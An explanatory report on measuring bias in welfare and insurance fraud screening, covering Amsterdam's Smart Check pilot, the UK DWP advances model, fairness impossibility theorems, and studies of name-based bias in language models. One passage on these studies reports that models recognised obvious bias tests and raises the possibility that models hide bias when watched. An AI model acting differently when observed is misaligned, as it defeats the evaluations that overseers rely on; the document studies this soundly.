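Even measures that show a gap in the same direction can differ on its size. The gap between the groups is 70% by the false positive rate but 29% by the wrongly flagged share. The 29% gap can also be reported as four percentage points, which sounds smaller still. One of the Dutch data specialists Weerts interviewed worried that presentation affects how people read the same data in this way.

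### Why the measures disagree

The explanation lies in the base rate, which here means the share of each group whose applications carried the label "worth investigating". Lighthouse Reports' figures are enough to work it out. With b for the base rate,

wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − b)

For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − b is 17.68 / 43.88, or about 0.40, so the base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants, it is 13.70 / 25.86, or about 0.53, so the base rate is about 47%. The rest of the counts follow, shown here for 10,000 people in each group.

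| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Rightly left alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-Dutch | 3,536 | 1,768 | 2,435 | 2,261 |
| Dutch | 2,088 | 1,370 | 2,614 | 3,928 |

The true positive rate is the share of cases worth investigating that the model flagged. It was 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch ones. This identity, a rearrangement of the earlier formula for the false discovery rate, ties the quantities together:

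FDR / (1 − FDR) = [(1 − b) / b] × (FPR / TPR)

FDR is the false discovery rate, FPR the false positive rate and TPR the true positive rate. For non-Dutch applicants, the right-hand side is 0.675 × 0.741 = 0.50, which gives a false discovery rate of 33.3%. For Dutch applicants, it is 1.127 × 0.582 = 0.656, which gives a rate of 39.6%.

The last term, FPR / TPR, is the inverse of the likelihood ratio from the earlier sections. A flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 for a non-Dutch applicant and 1.72 for a Dutch one, so it was weak evidence for both groups and weaker for non-Dutch applicants. Picking non-Dutch applicants at random would have been right 60% of the time, and the model was right 67% of the time. For Dutch applicants, the model raised the rate from 47% to 60%, about twice the improvement. The model's flags on non-Dutch applicants were "more accurate" only because a larger share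 of those applicants already carried the label.

The labels therefore matter a great deal. They came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If 7% of each group were really worth investigating and the model's true and false positive rates stayed the same, the false discovery rate would be 91% for non-Dutch applicants and 89% for Dutch applicants, and non-Dutch applicants would do worse on all four measures.

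The true and false positive rates might not stay the same. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, some of the model's "true positives" would be innocent people whom a caseworker had also suspected. The three measures that use labels can't detect a mistake that is in both the labels and the model's output.

Forgery presumably occurs in far fewer than 47% of cases. If 2% of cases involve forgery, the share of all cases wrongly flagged is 0.98 times the false positive rate, so an insurer would get almost the same answer from either measure. It would mainly need to decide whether to use one of these or the false discovery rate.

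### What the theorems prove

The same dispute arose earlier over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that Northpointe's made ProPublica's almost unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

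The proof is the identity above, rearranged:

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

If two groups have the same false discovery rate but different base rates, their false positive and true positive rates can't both be equal across the groups. The only useful exception is a system that never flags an honest person, because its false discovery and false positive rates are both zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

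- Among people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% really have the trait in question (calibration).
- People without the trait have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the trait have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people without the trait and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

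b = b·y + (1 − b)·x, and therefore b·(1 − y) = (1 − b)·x

If x and y are the same for both groups, this equation gives both groups the same b, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies equally to human judgement, so replacing the model with caseworkers would not avoid the problem.

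These theorems rule out certain combinations of equal rates, but they still allow the gaps between groups to shrink. Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. That did happen in Amsterdam, where the gap in false discovery rates grew as the gap in false positives shrank, but an invented example shows that it doesn't always happen.

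Suppose 4% of documents in group A and 2% in group B are forged, and a detector catches 80% of forgeries in both groups. Group A's scans are poor, so the detector flags 20% of that group's genuine documents, compared with 5% of group B's. The insurer then improves its upload app in two steps, which lowers group A's false positive rate first to 10% and then to 5%.

| | Group A at first | Group A after one step | Group A after two steps | Group B throughout |
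|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | 22.4% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | 20.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| False discovery rate | 85.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.4% |
| Wrongly flagged share | 19.2% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The first improvement narrows the gap on all four measures, even though the base rates differ. The second makes the error rates equal but widens the gap in false discovery rates, as Chouldechova's result implies. It would still be a mistake to cancel the second improvement, because it spares honest people in group A from false suspicion without affecting anyone in group B.

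Weerts warns that an organisation can close a gap by making more mistakes about the group it had treated better, which helps nobody. If the insurer had raised group B's false positive rate to 20%, a report that gave only the difference between the groups would show no gap. The report needs to give each group's rate as well as the difference.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications. An investigation could involve demands for bank records, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit, and it could hold up money the applicant needed. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million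 a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which shows how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, because postcodes can stand in for ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

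One enforcement officer then checked whether the case really was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third employee, from the income department, made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's machine-translated official entry on the model.

Smart Check's label was "worth investigating", and an application could merit investigation without containing a forgery. The applicant might have misunderstood a question, or two genuine documents might have given different addresses. An issuer can sometimes settle whether a document is forged, but whether an application is worth an investigator's time is a matter of judgement. Smart Check's error rates therefore don't measure how often an agent would mistake genuine documents for forgeries. The methods for comparing groups still apply to such an agent, as do many of the difficulties.

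The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to compare groups by the share wrongly flagged. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens. Those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. These differences appeared even though the model's inputs left out nationality and gender.

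The city also ran the same comparison on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the opposite for the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, and therefore weakened it in any model trained on that data.

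On the old applications, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same wrongly flagged share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap widened between full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate, and other people. The city told Pulitzer Center after publication that its bias analysis hadn't considered whether applicants had children.

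### The pilot

In a pilot in the summer of 2023, the city used the reweighted model to score nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the official register, in an entry written in advance, listed April to July.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Caseworkers had previously wrongly flagged the same groups more often. The model also sent more people for investigation than the old process, but each investigation was about as likely to find something.

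The extra investigations probably happened because more than half of the files used to train the model carried the label. A model trained on such files gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high, so the 0.56 threshold was too low. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a rate about 1 percentage point higher for men to one about 5 points higher for women. With more wrongly flagged people in both groups, the same 22% difference would be stronger evidence of bias. A pilot of 1,600 people can reveal a large bias but can't rule out a moderate one.

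The city's own verdict was milder: openresearch.amsterdam's *Project overview* reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" seems fair for the reasons above. The claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' account, because more investigations with the same success rate must mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports' version is easier to check because it published the counts behind it, though the city supplied those counts.

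European data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records with the journalists. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, they instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. Despite these flaws, an insurer or benefit office could let outside auditors work in the same way.

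Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

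### The city's measure and its critics

Amsterdam chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share because it wanted to evenly spread the harm of investigations without cause. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on how efficient the predictions were.

The measure is also easier to compute than the false positive rate. An organisation only has to find out which of the people it flagged were honest and count everyone else. For the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the unflagged people were honest.

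But even when two groups bear an equal burden, their honest members can face unequal risks. If the city had lowered the first model's wrongly flagged share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch 13.70%, all those mistaken flags would have fallen on the only 40% of non-Dutch applicants who, by the city's labels, had nothing to investigate. Their false positive rate would have been 34%, against 26% for the Dutch. Honest non-Dutch applicants would still have had good reason to complain, but the city's measure would have shown no problem.

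The false positive rate is the closest fit when the aim is to resist forgery without burdening honest people. The false discovery rate is still useful to someone who reads a flag and has to decide how much to believe it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that correcting one characteristic does not protect people who combine several. A model could treat migrants and women fairly on average and still mistreat migrant women. The arithmetic is easy to construct. With equal numbers in each box, suppose these were the wrongly flagged shares:

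| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dutch | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Non-Dutch | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Separate checks by nationality and gender can both find nothing even when suspicion falls unequally on a combination of the two. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, because five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 groups, and 1,600 applications would leave an average of 50 people in each. De Zwart concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed, and in early November 2023 he advised the city to stop. One could also conclude that the city should check the few combinations it has most reason to worry about. As Berkers noted, De Zwart's objection also applies to caseworkers.

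De Zwart's more basic objection was that a government shouldn't use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, also opposed the project itself. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some of the inputs, including age, after hearing its comments. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, running an algorithm over everyone was disproportionate. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, later understated this opposition, crediting the council with "valuable input".

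The council objected to how much suspicion there was, not how evenly the city spread it, so comparing groups cannot answer its complaint. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which gave every group the same share flagged and the same false positive rate, both 100%. The city could reply that caseworkers already screened every application and that a better model would mean fewer investigations. That was a reasonable hope in 2022, but the pilot did not support it.

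### Measuring an agent that checks documents

An organisation that wants to compare its agent's false positive rates first has to know which applicants were honest. It usually knows this only for the cases it chose to investigate because they looked suspicious. Weerts explains that reliable error rates require a random sample, in which every case is equally likely to be checked. Some of the specialists she interviewed found random checks hard to defend at work, because inspectors dislike checking cases that are almost certainly fine.

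When forgeries are rare, a random sample consists mostly of genuine documents, which are the ones needed to measure how often an agent wrongly flags honest people. If 2% of documents are forged, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 980 genuine ones. With a false positive rate of 5%, the agent would flag 49 of them, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 6.5%. The same sample has only about 20 forgeries, far too few to estimate how many the agent misses. Measuring how an agent treats honest people therefore takes much less work than measuring how well it catches forgers. Estimates for small groups are still imprecise. If the agent wrongly flags five of 100 genuine documents from a group, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

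The organisation also has to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. The EU's AI Act provides one, under strict conditions, for testing high-risk systems for bias. Some Dutch organisations have used postcode areas as a rough substitute, and others have looked to the national statistics office, which holds data on migration background.

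Other comparisons need no sensitive data. Weerts mentions that private landlords and childminders often can't supply records as professionally as housing associations and nursery chains, so their customers may face more checks. A benefit office could use the rent agreements it already has to compare false positive rates between tenants of private landlords and tenants of housing associations.

When a gap appears, organisations usually try to explain it by comparing similar people. If non-Dutch applicants send more unsigned documents, the organisation might compare only applicants with unsigned documents. This can hide the unequal suspicion it was trying to measure. In the earlier example of two equally honest groups, an agent that referred every unsigned document would send 5% of honest applicants in one group to an investigator and 70% in the other. Among applicants with unsigned documents,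 the difference disappears because the agent refers all of them. The comparison shows that unsigned documents cause the gap, but not that referring everyone who sends them is justified.

Under Dutch and EU law, as Weerts describes it, a rule that affects one group more than another must be justified separately. It must serve a legitimate aim, be effective, and be necessary and proportionate. It can fail if there is a less discriminatory alternative, even one that costs slightly more or works slightly less well. No fixed percentage decides whether a rule passes, and the American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of another's has no legal standing in the Netherlands.

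Weerts's interviewees wanted to test the other steps in the process as well as the flag. A caseworker may follow the agent too readily or add their own bias. Two groups flagged at the same rate could still differ in how often staff ask them for more papers, how long they wait for their money, or how many give up.

Applicants whose papers nobody can check are the hardest to include, because even auditing a random sample won't show which of their papers are genuine. Suppose an insurer audits 1,000 documents from a group that includes such applicants. It confirms that 600 are genuine, 30 of which the agent had flagged, and proves that 10 are forged. It can't verify the other 390, 78 of which the agent had flagged. If the insurer leaves out the unverified documents, it will report a false positive rate of 5%. The real rate could be anywhere from 3% to 16%, depending on which of the 390 are genuine.

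## Why some applicants are suspected more than others

Counting mistaken flags by group can show that an agent suspects some honest applicants more than others, but not why. One possible cause is a fraud score, which a statistical model trained on past cases gives each new case. An insurer or benefit office may include this score in the file the agent reads. Another is the agent's language model, which may have picked up prejudices about who cheats from the human writing it was trained on. An organisation needs to know the cause, because better records of past fraud would improve the score but not the language model.

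### How equal fraud produces unequal records

A fraud-scoring model has to learn from cases where someone established whether there was fraud. Usually these are only the cases that someone chose to investigate, a problem known as selective labels.

In an invented example, groups A and B each send an insurer 10,000 documents, of which 200 are forged. Investigators distrust group B, so they check 30% of its documents and 10% of group A's. They choose documents at random within each group, and every check is accurate.

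| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forged documents | 200 | 200 |
| Documents checked | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Forgeries found | 20 | 60 |
| Forgeries found, as a share of all documents | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Forgeries found, as a share of checked documents | 2% | 2% |

If the insurer treats unchecked documents as genuine, group B appears to forge three times as often as group A. A model trained on those records would give group B higher scores, although the groups are equally honest.

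The insurer could train the model only on the documents it checked. That works here because the investigators chose documents at random within each group, which real investigators rarely do. Suppose they check group A only after a tip-off and find 50 forgeries in 100 documents. In group B, they check 3,000 documents that look slightly odd and find 100 forgeries. Among checked documents, the forgery rate is 50% in group A and 3.3% in group B, so the model would rate group A as riskier. If unchecked documents count as genuine, the rate is 0.5% in group A and 1% in group B, so the model would rate group B as riskier. Both ratings are wrong, and the insurer couldn't tell that from its records.

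The scores then influence who is investigated next. In the first example, suppose the insurer can make 4,000 checks a year and divides them between the groups in proportion to the forgeries it found in each the year before. It found 20 in group A and 60 in group B, so group B gets 3,000 checks again, and the insurer can expect to find the same numbers again. The original prejudice continues to affect who is checked, even after the investigators who held it have left. If the insurer instead sends all its checks to the group with the worse record, it finds 80 forgeries in group B and none in group A, which a manager could easily take as proof that the score works.

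The training labels can also be wrong. If an applicant gives up when an investigator asks for another payslip, and the office records the case as fraud prevented, the model learns to flag people who struggle with paperwork.

### Stand-ins and impostors

Because other inputs can stand in for nationality, removing it from a model doesn't stop the model from treating nationalities differently, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

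A new bank account can be weaker evidence of forgery for a recent migrant than for a long-term resident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of forgers use a new account, compared with 10% of honest long-term residents and 40% of honest recent migrants. For a long-term resident, a new account has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, which is fairly strong evidence. For a recent migrant, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A score based on everyone's records would probably give a new account a single weight between the two, which is too high for migrants. An agent makes the same mistake with missing signatures when it ignores which issuers sign their documents.

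Fraudsters can also give a group a bad record by posing as its members. Suppose recent migrants send 10,000 applications, of which 200 are fraudulent, and a gang with stolen identities sends 300 more in migrants' names. The recorded fraud rate rises from 2% to 4.9% (500 of 10,300). Applications in migrants' names have become riskier, so migrants face more checks even though they are as honest as before. Comparing each applicant's face with the passport photo would separate the impostors from the migrants far better than a score based on features that both kinds of application share.

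### The UK advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances for fraud risk. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with low incomes, and an advance is a repayable sum that covers bills while new claimants wait for their first payment. A member of staff reviews the requests that the model rates as high risk and approves or rejects them. Like Smart Check, it is a statistical model that looks for many kinds of problems, rather than an agent that examines documents for forgery.

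The tool's official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes its training target as based on "historic Advances outcome data". The algorithm learned from past claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. This makes selective labels a concern, but the department withholds the description of its training data, so outsiders can't tell how the training handled requests that nobody had reviewed.

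The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group's requests to staff and how often staff then rejected them. The figures below are ratios, so 2.27 means 2.27 times as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referred to staff | Rejected after referral |
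|---|---|---:|---:|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred claimants aged 66 or older at 49 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44. The department advises caution about that figure because most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit, and claimants in this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

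The nationality figures raise the same fairness issue as the dispute over COMPAS. Staff rejected referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at similar rates, and the 3% difference was not statistically significant, so a referral was about equally likely to be a mistake in either group. But non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, so they also received about 2.27 times as many mistaken referrals per request. An official who judges the system by how often checks lead to rejections would see no problem, but an honest migrant would object to the higher risk of being wrongly referred.

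The model did worse by either standard for people over 45, because it referred them more often and was right about them less often. The department concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

The department counts a result as good if both ratios are on the same side of 1, however far apart they are. Couples passed because both of their ratios are below 1, even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and staff rejected their referred requests only about a quarter as often.

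All these figures count a rejection as a correct referral. If staff were stricter about foreign paperwork, some of the rejected migrants would have been honest, and the 0.97 would not show it. The department has one good safeguard against a related bias, which is rejecting someone just because the model flagged them. It makes this harder by not telling reviewers which requests the model referred or what scores they got, and by mixing in some low-risk requests. Reviewers can still see the applicant's nationality or age if these appear in the file.

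Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could measure, because it has everyone's date of birth. It asks claimants about others, such as ethnicity, in an optional questionnaire, but too few of the referred claimants responded to meet the 70% response rate it requires before analysing the answers. (In its analysis, the department counts race as a protected characteristic, but not nationality itself.) Because it could measure only age, the department also couldn't check combinations of characteristics, such as older women.

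### What "three times better" means

According to the assessment, the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random control group. The department compares the fraud rate among all high-risk requests with the rate in a randomly chosen mix of high-risk and low-risk requests that staff review.

The description is ambiguous, since the two kinds of request are combined "in equal proportions". This can't mean half of each. If h is the fraud rate among high-risk requests and l the rate among low-risk ones, a half-and-half sample would have a rate of (h + l) / 2. The model's advantage would be

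h / [(h + l) / 2] = 2h / (h + l)

which can never exceed 2. The reported 2.9 makes sense if the department took the same fraction of each kind, so that the sample resembled all requests.

On that reading, the share of referred requests that are fraudulent is 2.9 times the overall base rate. The department doesn't know the base rate precisely, but it estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5% by value. If the share by number of requests is similar, at least about 78% of referred requests are not fraudulent. With a base rate of 2%, that figure would be about 94%.

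### The department's defence and its critics

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) argues that it has to protect public money and that the alternative to targeting is to check everyone. It used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, whereas the model spares most honest people a check. A person makes every decision, and a rejected applicant can request another advance. Requests that staff approved after a referral had a median delay of one day, but that figure doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest applicants whom staff rejected.

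The department also argues that differences between groups needn't mean any group is more dishonest, because fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances and may resemble honest members of a group. The example of the gang shows that this can happen, but the published ratios can't show how much of the gap such misrepresentation explains. Nor does the explanation make the extra checks any easier for honest applicants. The NAO, the public spending watchdog, described older people and non-UK nationals as over-referred, and noted that this made them more likely to have to find extra evidence.

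Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote to Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests the model identified, directly saving less than £5 million. He credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, responds that such limited gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department did not tell Trendall's publication whether the savings exceed the cost of the tool. Trendall also counted 17 redacted fields in the transparency record.

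Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, argued that the department may have made its systems "untestable for discrimination" and used that as an excuse. The 70% threshold has a sound statistical purpose, since people who skip the questionnaire may differ from those who answer it. But the threshold only explains why the department can't use this data. The department could, for example, commission a survey of a random sample of referred claimants and work hard to get replies.

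Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* complained that the department wouldn't explain how it would decide that a system was non-discriminatory. The 2025 assessment partly answers this by stating a test, though a weak one. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model profiled around a million people in one year.

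The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, examined the model after hearing concerns about nationality. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), the IMA reported that the department had shown it that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and that it would take no further action. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because some of the evidence was classified. Even if the model doesn't use nationality, variables correlated with it could still produce the 2.27 ratio.

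The department was expected to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" during 2026. Its permanent secretary wrote to Parliament about the assessment on 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). To settle the argument over proportionality, the public needs to know how many honest people were referred for each fraudulent request, by nationality and age, before and after the retraining, which a new ratio to replace the 2.9 wouldn't show.

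In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the results broken down by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The reply gave no figures by group. It is presumably consistent with the department's use of the advances model, because that model refers requests to staff for review before payment. The department is also extending the approach to existing claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that it was testing a model to choose which of these to review, with staff making all the decisions.

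### Random checks and what they cost

Random checks break the feedback loop because they include people nobody suspected. They don't have to treat every case alike, as long as each case has some chance of a check and the organisation records that chance. It can then correct for the uneven checking:

estimated forgeries = forgeries found / chance of a check

In the first invented example, the correction divides the number of forgeries the insurer found in each group by the chance of a check. The insurer found 20 in group A with a 10% chance of a check, and 20 / 0.10 = 200. It found 60 in group B with a 30% chance, and 60 / 0.30 = 200. Both results match the true number of forgeries, although the uncorrected records made group B look three times worse.

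Dividing the number of forgeries found by the chance of a check doesn't work for kinds of cases that are never checked, because zero divided by zero has no answer. The result is also unreliable when the chance is very small. If the insurer checked only 1% of group A, it would look at 100 documents and expect to find two forgeries. But it would have a 13% chance of finding none, and might then conclude that group A never cheats.

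According to Schofield's letter, the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances, so it cannot give a precise fraud rate and infers a range from its wider statistics. Its control sample lets it compare the model with chance, but evidently doesn't provide a reliable fraud rate for advances as a whole.

Random checks fall mostly on honest people. Suppose 4% of applicants in one group forge documents, compared with 2% in another. An insurer would need to check about 1,140 people at random in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more than 2,200 of the 2,280 people checked would be honest. If each of them had to find another document, some would give up, as eligible people did in Arkansas and Kansas, and the insurer would have harmed them only to improve its data.

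The agent can avoid much of this by paying first and checking afterwards. It would have approved most of these claims anyway, so an insurer loses nothing extra by paying on time and then asking the garage about the invoice, and the claimant may never notice the check. This works less well for a prescription, because the patient may already have taken the drug, or for a document whose issuer doesn't reply. An unanswered random check doesn't show whether the document was forged, and people with weak paperwork will have this happen most often.

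The organisation should record which cases it checked at random and which it checked because someone suspected them. If it later trains a model on both kinds without weighting them to correct for how they were selected, the old bias will return.

### Testing a language model with different names

Even without a fraud score, an agent might treat applicants differently because of how its language model interprets their files. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same application under names that suggest different races or genders. Some of these studies have found that models favour minority applicants, while others have found that models penalise them.

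In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) attributed part of the disagreement to how researchers asked the question. He wrote 75 templates requesting help with medical bills, rent or education, and produced 600 appeals by varying the names to suggest four races and two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

When the models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favoured minorities. Appeals with Black-sounding names got 0.09 points more than those with White-sounding names, Hispanic names got 0.06 more, and Asian names got 0.05 more. When the same models ranked appeals, those with Asian names came 0.067 positions lower than those with White names. Hispanic names came 0.044 lower, though that could be chance, and Black names showed no effect. The direction of bias a study reports could therefore depend on which task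 it uses.

The models also behaved differently when the test was obvious. The typical model split the money equally every time when it was given the same appeal under several names. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each name a different story and rotating the stories so that each one appeared equally often with every group. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the comparisons by race, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because the figure averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences between stories can only raise it.

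The applicant's story mattered far more than the name. For example, people who had lost a job through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their need. Considering fault may be defensible when giving charity, but an insurance claimant's bad decisions have no bearing on whether the hospital bill is genuine. An agent could still judge the bill more likely to be forged because of those decisions.

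### A larger test finds little

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the change of direction also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. The researchers fixed the main test before collecting the data.

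The 36 planned comparisons covered three domains, four groups and three kinds of question. None showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Black applicants' ratings were still slightly higher, by 0.047 points, about half the advantage in FairFund-Bench.

A study can also miss a bias because it is too weak to detect it, so the researchers tested their method by planting known biases in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but was unreliable for the very small effects in dispute. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty against Black applicants as large as the 0.067 positions that Lukk found for Asian names in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

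When asked what an obvious test was for, the models identified it as a check for bias 89% of the time in their own words, and every time when they chose from a list. The experiment can't show whether they hide bias when they know someone is watching, or give tied ranks because a tie is a reasonable answer when applications are the same. The instructions allowed ties, and the models also gave equal ranks to every set of applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. But they usually took the hobby comparisons for bias tests too, so those ties fit either explanation.

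Without prompting, the models identified disguised tests as bias tests only 2% of the time. When they had to choose from a list of purposes, they picked bias testing for 70% of disguised tests, but also for 74% of comparisons with no racial contrast, because the list had suggested the answer. An insurer that asks its agent "was this a test?" could be misled in the same way.

The order of the applications had an effect at least about as large as any name did, with the applicant listed first gaining 0.11 positions. This would be a problem if a benefit office asked an agent to rank 50 files for investigation, but shuffling the files would fix it. The problem doesn't arise when the agent handles one claim at a time.

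### Insurance claims and painkillers

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) is the study closest to the work of a claims agent, because approving insurance claims is one of its ten kinds of decision. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 3,000 short cases and gave 11 models pairs of versions of them. Changing a name or another sign of identity reversed 2.2% of decisions. Changing the prestige of a source, such as from a Harvard study to a community college study, reversed 5.8%, and switching between positive and negative wording of the same fact reversed 5.0%.

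The researchers also measured how often trivial changes, such as different punctuation, reversed a decision. The rate was about 5%, so names had no detectable effect. The average rates for prestige and wording were hardly higher, despite the paper's emphasis on them, but prestige reversed 22.6% of investment recommendations. A claims agent similarly influenced by prestige would hurt people whose evidence comes from a small clinic or an unknown garage.

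Reversal rates also don't show which group the reversals favour. If 22 of 1,000 cases are reversed, 11 could favour each group, which would be random error, or all 22 could go against the same group, which would be discrimination.

Basu and Chakraborty got better results by having the model extract facts and ordinary code make the decision, much like the design that protects an agent from injected instructions. Reversals fell for seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. They rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because it extracted facts inconsistently from the same file, which fixed rules can't correct.

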